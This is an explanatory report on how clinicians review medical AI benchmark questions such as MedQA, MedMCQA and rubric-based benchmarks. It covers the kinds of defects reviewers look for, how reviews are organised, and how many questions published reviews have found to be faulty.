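# Expert review of medical benchmark questions: how many reviewers, what they check, and what they miss

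## Medical benchmark questions and the clinicians who check them

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI model handles medical knowledge and clinical reasoning. A person or a program compares the model's answers with the stored ones, and the score is the share that match. If a stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly can lose a mark, so benchmark builders often ask doctors and other clinicians to check the questions. In this report, a reviewer is a clinician who judges a question someone else wrote or a model's answer, and a panel is the group of reviewers who judge the same question or answer. Reviewers check questions for defects, which are faults that make a mark misleading, such as a wrong stored answer, missing information, or two options that are both right.

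### What a question consists of

The best-known benchmark of the exam type is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from questions for medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. One of the US questions describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells, but no bacteria grow from it in the laboratory. The four options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (a sexually transmitted bacterium), lupus (an autoimmune disease), the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. The answer key, which is used to score the model, lists *Chlamydia*.

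A reviewer has to check that the case description, the options and the key fit together. White cells in the urine with no bacterial growth are also a classic sign of tuberculosis of the urinary tract, but the short history and the trip make *Chlamydia* the better choice. If a copying error removed those two details, the key would be harder to defend, even if the key itself was unchanged. If someone replaced syphilis with gonorrhoea among the options, a careful doctor might hesitate, because a routine urine culture can miss gonorrhoea as well. Most of MedQA's US questions need this kind of reading. In a sample of 100, Jin and colleagues counted 98 built around a patient's case and two that tested a single fact. In the mainland Chinese set, 75 of 100 tested a single fact.

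Some benchmarks require a number instead of a letter. In *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) paired patient notes with formulas and scoring systems that doctors use. In one example, the model must calculate a man's LDL cholesterol from his total cholesterol (215 mg/dL), HDL cholesterol (10) and triglycerides (385). The formula is total minus HDL minus a fifth of the triglycerides, so 215 − 10 − 77 = 128. GPT-4, the best model they tested, set up the calculation correctly but answered 142. For most formulas the marking allows an error of 5% either way, here roughly 122 to 134, so 142 is marked wrong. These questions have no answer options that could be flawed, but the key is right only if its makers chose the right formula and read the right values from the note. Later audits found many of the original keys wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute, according to *Tool-Augmented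 Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026).

Advice to a patient fits neither format. Several quite different replies may all be good medicine, and *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, gives this as its reason for not relying on a single reference answer. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a marker checks one by one. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), criteria can add or subtract points. For example, an answer gains points if it identifies norovirus as the likely cause and loses points if it wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection. The marker adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If the weights were 5 for naming norovirus, 3 for advising fluids and −4 for suggesting antibiotics, a reply that did all three would score (5 + 3 − 4) /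 8, or one half. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria for every case, some common to many cases (safety, clear communication) and some written for that case only. Any criterion in a rubric can be wrong, just as an answer key can.

### Where the questions come from and how faults get in

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues list three exam-preparation websites as the sources of MedQA's English questions: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Descriptions of MedQA usually trace these questions to the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which is only loosely true. The collection mixes questions from real exams with mock ones, and a mock question may not have gone through an examining board's checks.

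Copying the questions then adds more faults. The MedQA team used a program to scrape the US questions from the web, then shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question to stay within fair-use law. Some images were lost in the process. A practising physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, found a MedQA question about a patient with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and low blood pressure. The right next step depends on an ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, which was missing. Two doctors reviewed MedQA questions in 2020 but did not check the answer keys. They took 100 questions from each of the three national sets and judged whether the textbooks supplied to the models contained enough to answer them, which was true for 88% of the US questions.

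*MedMCQA* (2022) is far larger, with 194,000 questions of the kind set in Indian medical entrance exams. The same physician found a question in it that reads, in full, "Blockers are indicated in", with the options phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety and mania. The word "beta" is presumably missing from the start. Nobody is likely to reread every question in a set this large, so a missing word can go unnoticed for years.

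Case reports, the accounts of single patients that doctors publish in journals, are a second source. MedR-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the suite, has 1,453 cases that GPT-4o rearranged from published reports into a summary, a chain of reasoning and an outcome. Because a case report usually includes the diagnosis, someone has to end the question late enough to include the decisive test result but before the text gives the diagnosis away. Reports that cover several visits may also give the same measurement several times with different values, and Khandekar and colleagues sometimes found it hard to tell which value came from the first day of admission, the one they needed.

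Clinicians also write material from scratch. The largest such effort in the suite is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote rubrics. Expert authorship avoids scraping errors, but authors know what they meant and can't easily see how a reader will interpret it. Khandekar and colleagues had clinicians write patient notes for scoring systems that no public note fitted. They gave each writer a table of values to convey and asked them to avoid stating the categories outright. For instance, the writer should describe lasting tiredness and raised liver enzymes instead of "mild" liver disease. The reader has to infer the table's values from these descriptions and may arrive at different ones.

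The sample note in those instructions has this problem. It illustrates the Wells criteria, a points score for the likelihood of a blood clot in the lung. The table lists signs of a clot in the leg as absent, but the note describes a woman whose left calf is swollen, tender and warm. By the usual point values, the table comes to 7 and the note to 10, so a model that read the note correctly would be marked wrong.

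Language models now write benchmark questions too. Warner and colleagues describe how a model drafted 8,850 questions for PubHealthBench from passages of UK public-health guidance. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones, and experts annotated 760 of the questions by hand, about one in twelve. The guidance came from the government's website on a single day in January 2025, so the answer key can become outdated when the guidance changes. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had two models write exam questions from textbook passages. The person or model answering does not see the passage, and eight questions, four in English and four in French, could not be answered without further context.

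### Four different jobs

Papers often use "expert validation" for any clinician involvement, which can mean writing a question, reviewing it, answering it to provide a human score for comparison, or marking a model's answers. Only reviewing is meant to check that a question is sound, and the four jobs differ greatly in how much assurance they give that it is.

Writing and reviewing can overlap. For *MedRealMM*, a language model drafts each rubric from the original doctor's reply, and physicians review it, requesting revisions until they have no more changes to ask for. They remove criteria that fit only the wording of that reply. In *LiveMedBench*, software turns physicians' replies into criteria. The medical content still comes from physicians, but answering a patient is not the same as approving a rubric.

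The clearest demonstration that reviewing questions is separate from answering them comes from Griot and colleagues. They invented an organ, the Glianorex, and had language models write textbooks and exam questions about it, to test how well models do on multiple-choice questions about a subject they can't have studied. The models averaged 64%. Two physicians rated the quality of 100 of the questions, giving average ratings of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7. The same physicians also answered the questions without having seen the textbooks, and each got 27% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

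The reviewers gave the questions nearly perfect ratings, although they had no means of knowing whether any answer in the key was correct. They could judge only whether the questions were clear and looked like those of a real exam. This limit is obvious when the questions are about an invented organ, but it may also apply, less visibly, when a general physician rates questions on a rare childhood cancer.

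When a good doctor's answer differs from the answer key, a human baseline score alone doesn't show which is wrong. Baselines also depend heavily on who takes the test. Jin and colleagues gave none for MedQA, on the grounds that the best medical students get almost full marks while weaker ones fail.

Marking comes last and takes the key or rubric as given. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, has rubrics designed to be explicit enough for an undergraduate who has not yet started medical school to apply, and the intended marker is usually a language model. This makes marking cheap and consistent, but it also means that a conscientious marker will apply a wrong criterion every time. Warner and colleagues noticed an exception in which some recent models, used as markers, have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. They call this both a benefit and an issue.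 The score then depends partly on the marker's own knowledge.

### Why faults matter more as scores rise

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of the 1,273 US test questions correctly and missed about 806. If 2% of the answer keys were wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 25 questions would be affected. Those could explain at most about 3% of the missed questions, so people comparing systems in 2020 had little reason to worry about wrong keys.

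Vals AI, a company that tests models made by others, uses 2,000 questions sampled from *MedQA*. In its table of 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 leads with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. o1 therefore loses about 70 marks in 2,000. If 2% of the answer keys were wrong in this sample too, 40 questions would be affected. If o1 gave the medically correct answer to all 40, wrong keys would account for more than half of its lost marks.

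First and third place are 0.15 percentage points apart, or three questions out of 2,000. Three wrong answer keys could change the order, but only if the models answer the faulty questions differently, with one giving the right answer and another giving the answer in the wrong key. A model may match a wrong key because it saw the question in training. MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI warns that models could have been trained on it. Even if every key were correct, a lead of three questions could be due to chance. The ranking is also hard to take seriously because it places o1, a model from 2024, above OpenAI's much later GPT 5.4.

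Vals AI has archived the test as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates new models, and has stopped running it on new releases. Running another model would do little to explain the last 3.5%. That requires people to recheck the questions, as physicians have since done with MedQA's answer keys. How far to trust the result depends on what the reviewers check, how many of them a question needs, and which faults they could not have found however carefully they looked.

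## What reviewers check in a question

The physician who read benchmark samples for Warner and colleagues checked whether each question was clearly worded, whether it gave enough clinical context for an answer, and whether its options were correct and appropriate. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, had four medical students look for similar faults in MedicalAgentsBench, which collects 862 hard questions from eight older datasets. The students also rejected questions that had no bearing on clinical work.

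| Defect | A question has it when |
|---|---|
| Missing information | a competent clinician can't choose an answer without a figure, value or passage that is absent |
| Wrong key | the stored answer contradicts established knowledge or current guidelines |
| Several defensible answers | the facts given don't make one option better than another that competent clinicians would choose |
| Unintelligible wording | a competent reader can't work out what to answer |
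| Irrelevance | answering takes no medical knowledge or clinical reasoning |

### Missing information and wrong keys

One MedQA question describes a healthy 23-year-old woman who is embarrassed by her nails. It refers to a photograph of them and asks what else a doctor would probably find. The question can't be answered because the photograph is missing and the text doesn't describe the nails.

A doctor can sometimes still answer a question when its figure is missing. Shao and colleagues' students removed a MedQA question because it came without its image. The text describes a 60-year-old man with a rash that steroids hadn't cleared. He has scaly patches, plaques, widespread redness and a solid growth that makes the dermatologist suspect cancer. These are classic signs of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and the answer marked correct is "tumor arising from cutaneous T cells".

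Warner and colleagues' physician rejected a question on similar grounds, because it referred to a missing study summary. Among patients in that study with low CD4 counts (few of the immune cells that HIV attacks), those who took their HIV drugs reliably had about half the risk of lymphoma. Patients with higher counts had no such benefit. The examinee has to explain this difference, and the question gives enough numbers to recognise it as effect modification, the statistical term for an effect that varies between groups. In both cases the reviewers noticed a gap that probably didn't change the answer.

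The opposite mistake is more serious. Shao and colleagues print several questions to illustrate how many steps of reasoning an answer takes. In one, an elderly man with heart failure receives a drug that changes his heart's performance "as depicted with the dashed line", and the examinee must say how the drug works. The options describe the mechanisms of digoxin, nitrates, spironolactone and beta-blockers, all of which doctors use in heart failure. The examinee needs the graph to choose between them, and a text-only benchmark doesn't include it. All four students counted four reasoning steps, and the paper presents the question as a good example of multi-step reasoning.

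Some wrong answer keys take a minute to confirm. The students found a speech pathology question whose key gave the ninth cranial nerve as the one for chewing, when any anatomy textbook gives the fifth. Other errors need a specialist. Another printed example asks for the minimum number of lobes, or growth centres, that form a tooth, and its key gives one, while dental anatomy textbooks usually give four. Medical students learn little dentistry, and nothing in the wording would have made them suspicious.

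### Garbled and irrelevant questions

*MedMCQA* has a question that begins "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than" and offers four heights. Warner and colleagues' physician couldn't understand it. It probably means "short-statured primigravida", a short woman in her first pregnancy, and an editor could fix it in seconds. An editor may also be able to fix a question on the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop that widens the pupil. Its options run from 0.01 to 0.04 without units. The drops commonly come at 1%, so software may have turned percentages into decimals. A question about the correct blade angle for scaling teeth can't be fixed without the original, because its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D.

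Poor wording can distract a reviewer from another defect. One question begins "HIV can -" and gives the options "Cross blood-brain barrier", "RNA virus", "Inhibited by 0.3% H₂O₂" and "Thermostable". The physician objected that the options don't fit the opening, but correcting the grammar would still leave three true statements. If the examiners wanted the false one, the answer would be "Thermostable" and the question is missing the word "except".

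An irrelevant question can still have a correct answer key. Shao and colleagues' students removed 21 questions: five for wrong answers, five for poor clinical context and 11 for irrelevance. One of the 11, from a set labelled "health", was about how marital satisfaction changes over a long marriage. A correct answer to it would count towards a model's medical reasoning score, even though the question doesn't test medical reasoning.

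Relevance also depends on what a benchmark is for. Warner and colleagues' physician saw no clinical relevance in a PubMedQA question on whether rates of walking and cycling to school vary around five schools in Louisiana. But PubMedQA tests whether a model can draw conclusions from research abstracts, and the question may be fine for that purpose.

### When two next steps are both sound

Questions about the "next best step" are the hardest to classify. One of Shao and colleagues' examples, also from MedQA, describes a 30-year-old man with several weeks of fatigue, weakness and abdominal pain. He has lost weight, and his skin has turned bronze without sun exposure. His blood pressure is 99/70 and his pulse is 63. He very probably has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol and aldosterone. Two of the four options are sensible. One is to start replacing both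 hormones, and the other is to order an ACTH stimulation test, which would confirm the diagnosis by showing whether the glands respond to the hormone that normally stimulates them. The answer marked correct is to start treatment.

Untreated Addison's disease can kill, and the man's blood pressure is low, which favours treating him now. But the treatment is lifelong, the test is quick, and nothing in the description suggests an emergency. The Endocrine Society's 2016 guideline recommends testing first when the patient's condition allows it, and treating before the results are back when the symptoms are severe. The right answer therefore depends on how ill this man is, which is unclear from the question. Many doctors would take blood and start the tablets on the same day, but that isn't one of the options.

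All four students counted five reasoning steps in this question, the top level of the scale. High scores can mean weighing competing hypotheses, but the printed explanation doesn't include any such weighing. It goes from suspicion to treatment without mentioning the test.

Choosing between two reasonable actions is a large part of medicine, and a benchmark without such questions would miss much of what doctors do. To tell whether such a question tests skill or is defective, a reviewer can try to name the fact in the case that decides between the options. If the man were vomiting and confused with a blood pressure of 70/40, treatment should come first. If he felt only a little tired and had normal blood pressure, testing first would be right. The question is defective if reviewers have to supply the deciding fact themselves or if they name different ones. The Addison's question is therefore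 defective as printed, although changing one line would fix it.

Some question formats account for uncertainty in their scoring. Warner and colleagues' suite includes 750 questions from script concordance tests, in which the examinee judges how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. These tests usually give credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose the same answer, so more than one answer can earn credit when the experts disagree.

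An incomplete key is a milder problem. In a question from CareQA, a benchmark based on Spanish healthcare exams, a diabetic patient has a high fever and a large abscess near the anus, and the key is surgical drainage. The physician pointed out that the patient should also receive antibiotics. This is correct, but drainage is still the best of the four options, one of which is to give antibiotics and wait. The omission would matter more if the question had no options, because a reply that recommended both treatments would be better than the reference answer. Warner and colleagues allow for this in their marking instructions for the open-ended version, where they warn that reference answers are often incomplete.

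### What examining boards add

The National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the US licensing exam, publishes a guide to writing exam questions. The guide allows wrong options to be partly right, as long as experts can rank all the options on a single scale and agree on the best. It also recommends covering the options and trying to answer from the question alone. "HIV can -" fails this test. The Addison's question passes in one sense, because a doctor can easily suggest a next step, but two doctors may suggest different ones.

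Much of the guide deals with flaws that leave the answer key correct. Some help an examinee who doesn't know the medicine, as when the right option is the longest or the only one that fits the grammar. Others make a question harder for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as needlessly complicated options or vague words like "often". Such flaws are common. In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, Steven Downing (2005) had three raters examine four tests for first- and second-year medical students. Between 36% and 65% of the questions on each test broke at least one item-writing rule, and the flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound ones on the same material.

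A benchmark reviewer who rejected every question with such a flaw might throw out half the benchmark. It makes more sense to record these flaws separately from defects, because a clue in the wording can raise a model's score without causing any answer to be marked incorrectly. Examining boards also have a safeguard that benchmarks rarely use. They include new, unscored questions in live exams and compare how strong and weak candidates answer them before deciding which to keep.

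### What a rubric adds to the work

A reviewer of a rubric has to check every criterion for medical correctness, and a single error can invalidate a whole task. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks in an electronic health record system, such as working up an abnormal result or prescribing a drug. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it. If 2% of the checkpoints were wrong (a hypothetical figure), there would be about 13 errors, which could invalidate up to 13 of the 100 tasks.

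Reviewers need to check the weights separately. In the earlier norovirus example, doubling the penalty for wrongly suggesting antibiotics would cut the reply's score from one half to zero. No textbook gives the right penalty, so reviewers have to judge how much harm the advice could do compared with the good in the rest of the reply.

Missing criteria are harder to spot because nothing in the rubric points to them. If a rubric on vomiting and diarrhoea has no criterion for warning signs, a reply that never tells the patient when to seek urgent help can still get full marks. Reviewers are more likely to notice the gap if they list what a good reply should contain before they read the rubric.

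Too many criteria can also be a problem. Liu and colleagues found that when two leading models failed at clinical reasoning, they rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, their reasoning was broadly right but left out a required detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Such an omission is a weakness of the model only if a good specialist would always have included the detail, and the reviewers of the checkpoints have to judge that.

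Finally, two markers should read a criterion in the same way. "Advises a review within one week" is clearer than "advises appropriate follow-up", which leaves each marker to decide what is appropriate. *PhysicianBench* avoids the problem for some checkpoints by using a program to check the record for a prescription with the required drug, dose and frequency. For others, a language model grades the agent's reasoning as pass, partial or fail, which requires a definition of "partial".

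According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the model that marks answers for HealthBench agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model can mark answers in place of a doctor, but it doesn't show that the criteria are clear. If doctors read a vague criterion in different ways, they will agree with each other less often, and a model can match that lower rate.

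### How reviews are organised

In the simplest workflow, one reviewer reads each question once and writes a comment, as Warner and colleagues' physician did. This takes little work and finds obvious faults, but nobody checks the reviewer, so a doubtful objection like the one about the study summary goes unchallenged.

Shao and colleagues added a group discussion to the review. The four students first went through ten sample questions together to agree on the criteria, then reviewed their assigned questions separately. If any student flagged a question, the group discussed it and removed it if at least two students agreed that the concern was valid. This keeps one student's mistake from removing a sound question, but it does less to catch missed defects, because the group doesn't discuss questions that nobody flags.

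*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned recent case reports into sets of multiple-choice questions, usually three to six per case. One language model wrote the questions, another criticised them, and a third rejected those that looked flawed. Physicians from a team of 239 reviewed the remaining 1,869 sets. For each set, one physician checked the questions against the case report and judged whether someone without the report could work out the answers. A senior physician then reviewed these verdicts. If the two disagreed, the first physician revised the verdicts and the senior physician reviewed them again, until they agreed. The review took about 1,770 physician hours, a little under an hour per set, and cost roughly $42,000.

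The physicians reached consensus in the first loop for 1,286 of the 1,407 cases in the finished benchmark (91.4%). Another 109 cases needed a second loop, and 12 needed a third. These figures cover only the finished benchmark, so they leave out the 47 sets dropped in the physicians' review, which cut the total from 1,869 to 1,822.

The benchmark is in English, but the physicians also read the questions in Chinese translations by OpenAI's o3. Wang and colleagues tested the translations and found them equivalent to professional ones 99.2% of the time. A fluent translation can still hide an ambiguity in the original, so this review was poorly suited to finding faults of wording.

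Another common arrangement has an author, a reviewer and an adjudicator who settles their disagreements. In OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional*, which tests models on conversations that physicians wrote with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, three or more physicians write and adjudicate each rubric over three phases. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides about the benchmark, presents this process as a reason to trust the benchmark. Repeated adjudication should remove many errors and vague criteria. But physicians who revise a shared draft until they agree have produced one joint opinion, which is weaker evidence than three matching opinions formed independently.

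For *PhysicianBench*, clinicians approve edits that a language model drafts. An expert first uses a checklist to review the clarity of the instructions, the medical accuracy, the checkpoints, and whether the task matches the patient's record. The model then turns the expert's comments into specific changes. If a corrected dose also appears in a checkpoint, for example, the model should propose changing it there too. Physicians compare the text before and after each change, then approve or reject it. Rejected changes go back for another round until the physicians have approved everything. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the 100 tasks this way. The method leaves a clear record of who objected to what, but it relies heavily on the first reading. Later rounds focus on the proposed edits, so a fault that the first expert missed may go unnoticed.

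### Answering first, and judging alone

A reviewer who sees the key first tends to look for reasons why it is right. One of Shao and colleagues' printed explanations shows how this can go wrong. The patient delivers packages and has a high fever, chest pain, a dry cough and a wide shadow near the heart on his X-ray. The key, "D-glutamate capsule", is correct because these are signs of inhaled anthrax and the anthrax bacterium has such a capsule. The explanation supports the same option with a wrong diagnosis, infection with pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, and wrongly states that pneumococcus has this capsule. Someone who had diagnosed pneumococcus before seeing the key would have found no option that fitted, and so would have had reason to reconsider.

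Answering a question before seeing the key helps reviewers identify the defect. If they confidently choose a different option, the key may be wrong. If two options seem equally good, the question may be ambiguous, and if they can't choose at all, it may be missing information. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, especially outside their specialty, but disagreeing with the key prompts them to check a textbook.

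The *LiveClin* protocol has physicians compare each question with the source report, which contains the answer, before they judge whether an examinee could solve it. The model that screens the questions beforehand follows the same order, but it is told to "erase all memory" of the report before the second check. People can't forget the report on demand, but swapping the two steps would solve the problem with almost no extra work.

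A second reviewer who sees the first verdict has a similar difficulty. If 100 questions have defects and the first reviewer finds 60, a second reviewer of equal skill who works alone should find about 24 of the remaining 40, assuming those defects are no harder to spot. If the second reviewer sees that the first marked all 40 "sound" and defers to that verdict on half of the 24 they doubt, they will report only 12. The two reviewers will also appear to agree more often. The 91.4% in *LiveClin* is therefore the rate at which the second physician accepted the first one's work, and two physicians judging separately might have agreed less.

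An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that notes from an earlier check influence reviewers. Using 200 case reports, they found that physicians passed 93.0% of model-written questions without the screening model's notes and 89.5% with them. They think the notes helped physicians notice subtle flaws, which is plausible. Physicians passed 98.4% of the questions that the screening model had approved, which could reflect either good screening or physicians' trust in the model's approval. Other physicians would have to review the same questions without the notes to distinguish between these explanations.

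A second check is independent if the second reviewer answers the question and records a verdict before, rather than after, opening the first reviewer's notes. The two reviewers then discuss any differences. This takes little more time than an inspection, since the second reviewer has to read the question anyway.

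## How many questions expert review has found to be faulty

The best worked example of an expert review is the relabelling of MedQA's US test set in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced Med-Gemini, a family of Google models adapted for medicine, and reported a score of 91.1% on MedQA, then a record. Physicians re-examined all 1,273 test questions, including the answer keys that the 2020 reviewers had left alone, to see how many of the lost marks were due to flaws in the benchmark.

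### The MedQA relabelling

Eighteen primary care physicians in the United States rated the questions, with at least three independently rating each one. Each rating took 255 seconds on average, for a total of at least 270 hours, or about 15 per physician. Nobody told the physicians to use reference material or checked whether they did.

In the first step, a physician saw the question and its four options without the answer key. The physician first judged whether any option was appropriate, which identifies questions with no right answer among the options, and then selected one or more. Allowing several answers reveals ambiguity, such as two equally good treatments, that a forced single choice would hide. The physician then noted whether the question referred to something absent, such as a figure or lab results, and whether having it would change the answer. It would for the question with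 the missing nail photograph, but not for the one with a missing image of a rash that the text describes well enough.

In the second step, the physician saw the official answer and reported whether their own answer had changed. If it had, they answered again. Saab and colleagues counted a rating as reporting a wrong official answer if the physician's final selection still left that answer out, and as reporting ambiguity if the selection included more than one option. Because physicians didn't see the official answer until the second step, it couldn't bias their verdicts on missing information.

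Under unanimous voting, a question counts as faulty only if all three members of a committee report the fault. By that rule, 7.4% of the test set was faulty. About 48 questions (3.8%) lacked information, about 37 (2.9%) had a wrong answer key and about 9 (0.7%) were ambiguous. Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Majority voting, which requires only two of the three members, raised it to 92.9% but discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

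Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only slightly, considering how many questions were removed. Based on these percentages, it had matched the answer key on about four fifths of the questions removed under the unanimous rule, a lower rate than on the rest. Nearly all of the gain came from removing questions with wrong keys. Removing those with missing information made no significant difference.

### Committees drawn by lot

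The committees in these results are simulated. For each question, a program drew three ratings at random from those collected, and it could draw the same physician's rating more than once. It then applied the voting rule, removed the questions judged faulty and computed the model's accuracy on the rest. Saab and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and reported the average accuracy and its spread, which shows how far the result depends on which physicians happened to rate a question. The spread was small, at 0.2 percentage points under unanimous voting and 0.38 under majority voting.

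Because physicians are drawn with replacement, the same one can appear more than once on a simulated committee. If three physicians rated a question and one rejected its key, that physician fills all three places on 1 of 27 committees, so the key counts as unanimously rejected about 4% of the time. If two rejected it, the key counts as unanimously rejected on 8 of 27 committees, or 30%. The 2.9% is therefore an average over simulated committees, and some of it comes from keys that at least one real physician accepted.

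Individual verdicts on the keys matched the unanimous verdict in 87.6% of ratings. A mismatch can arise only when a physician rejects a key that a colleague accepts, so this happened in about one rating in eight. Assuming three physicians rated each question, these rejections would contribute about 1.4 of the published 2.9 percentage points even if each came from the only physician to reject that key. Counting only the keys that every physician rejected would therefore probably give half the published figure or less.

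Saab and colleagues describe the agreement as high, at 94% for missing information, 94.6% for ambiguity and 87.6% for wrong keys. But a physician who accepted every key without reading the question would have matched the unanimous verdict about 97% of the time. On the questions that Med-Gemini got wrong, agreement on wrong keys fell to 74.6%. Physicians and the model may have had trouble with the same questions because the keys were wrong or because the questions were hard.

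### Correction or deference

Before the physicians saw the answer key, two raters' answers to the same question overlapped by about 50% on average. Afterwards, they overlapped by about 75%. If each physician had picked a single option and the wrong choices had been evenly spread, these figures would mean that a physician chose the official answer about two times in three before seeing it and 86% of the time afterwards. By this rough estimate, nearly one in five ratings changed to the official answer after the physicians saw it.

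Physicians who first chose a different answer may have accepted the official one because they recognised that it was right. MedQA covers many specialties, and a primary care physician who last studied some of this material for an exam may choose badly in four minutes. Physicians may also have deferred to the official answer, either assuming despite their doubts that the examiners knew better or finding a reason to accept it once they saw it.

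Among the questions left after majority voting had removed those with missing information or wrong keys, physicians chose an average of 1.065 options before seeing the answer key and 1.119 after. Some evidently added the key to their own answer instead of replacing it, which looks like deference or at least politeness. A rating that includes the key also doesn't count as a report that the key is wrong. But about five extra options per 100 ratings are far too few to explain the jump in overlap, so most physicians who changed their response must have dropped their first answer.

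Most of the keys are right, so most of these moves were towards the right answer, whether the physicians were deferring to the key or correcting their own mistakes. The motive matters for the few wrong keys, which the review was supposed to find. A physician who spots a wrong key and then defers to it isn't counted as an objector, so if deference was common, 2.9% is too low. If physicians were mostly correcting their own mistakes, the figure could even be too high, because some of the remaining objectors were generalists who were mistaken and had no textbook open. Showing some physicians a deliberately false key and counting how many accepted it would help to show how common deference was, but the study didn't include such a test.

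*FindTheFlaws* (2025) ran into a similar problem when it asked clinicians to judge a model's answers to difficult MedQA questions. When two clinicians both disagreed with the key, the researchers couldn't tell whether the question was hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians were following British practice on an American question. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right by the answer key. The first reviewers' rate of agreement with the model then fell to 57.6%, while the second reviewers' rate stayed at about 54%. Only some reviewers seem to adjust to what they hear about the official answers.

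### Checking MedQA against its sources

Tracing a question to its source is another way to avoid deference. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) took the 63 test questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong and looked up each one in the question bank MedQA had copied it from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous in MedQA's version, and the banks had since corrected them. These 26 questions account for 41% of o1's apparent errors.

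One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur who struggles to feed. The options for the underlying cause include a deletion on chromosome 22 and the mother's drinking in pregnancy, either of which can cause heart defects. The question bank later added that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, but MedQA still has the old text. The spasm is a sign of low calcium, which points to the chromosome deletion.

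The 26 faulty questions are about 2% of the test set, well below the 7.4% from the relabelling, but they are only a minimum. The search covered only questions that o1 had missed, so it excluded any where o1 matched a wrong answer key or answered correctly without a missing figure. It did find a question about a woman with heartburn that had lost a chest scan. The physicians were poorly placed to catch this kind of fault, because the question's text never mentions the scan and Saab and colleagues had asked only about missing material that the question refers to.

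### MMLU's health subjects

MMLU is a general benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, several of them medical. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 100 questions from each subject and released the result as MMLU-Redux. The 14 annotators were co-authors, not a panel of clinicians. They checked first whether the question and options were clear, then whether there was exactly one right answer, and finally whether that answer matched the answer key. They were also supposed to search for the original question online and, if they couldn't find it, to look for evidence in textbooks or on websites such as the World Health Organization's.

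Gema and colleagues found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions. Thirty-three had the wrong answer marked as correct, including one where the marked answer was to send EU and US army teams to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the questions were easy, and they suspect the errors arose when someone extracted the answers from a virology textbook's quizzes. Human sexuality had 17 faulty questions, human ageing 12, college medicine four and nutrition two. Anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine had one each, and medical genetics had none. The average across the nine subjects is 10.6%, but it falls below 5% without virology, so it is a poor guide to medical questions in general.

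Checking sources is a good way to catch copying errors, and a reviewer doesn't need to be a doctor to see that an answer key contradicts the textbook it came from. It helps less when two treatments are both reasonable. Even with sources available, the annotators agreed less on whether a question was faulty in virology (Cohen's kappa 0.67) and human sexuality (0.64) than in college chemistry (0.95) and formal logic (1.0). A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

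### MedXpertQA

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) used expert review while building *MedXpertQA*. They collected 37,543 questions, mostly from licensing and specialty board exams, and kept the hard ones. Two language models then reworded the questions, so that a model under test was less likely to have seen them, and added wrong options to give each text-only question ten options in total. Licensed physicians reviewed the resulting 4,683 questions and removed 223, or 4.8%.

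The physicians corrected most of the questions they flagged, so the share with faults was much higher. The published error counts add up to 968, about 21% of the questions if none is counted in two categories. The largest group was 399 text questions with options that didn't fit the question. Another 290 questions, 217 of them with images, contained inconsistent information. The language models introduced most of these faults. The review guidelines told physicians to check the original question for errors, then compare the new version with it. The list of errors has no category for wrong answer keys.

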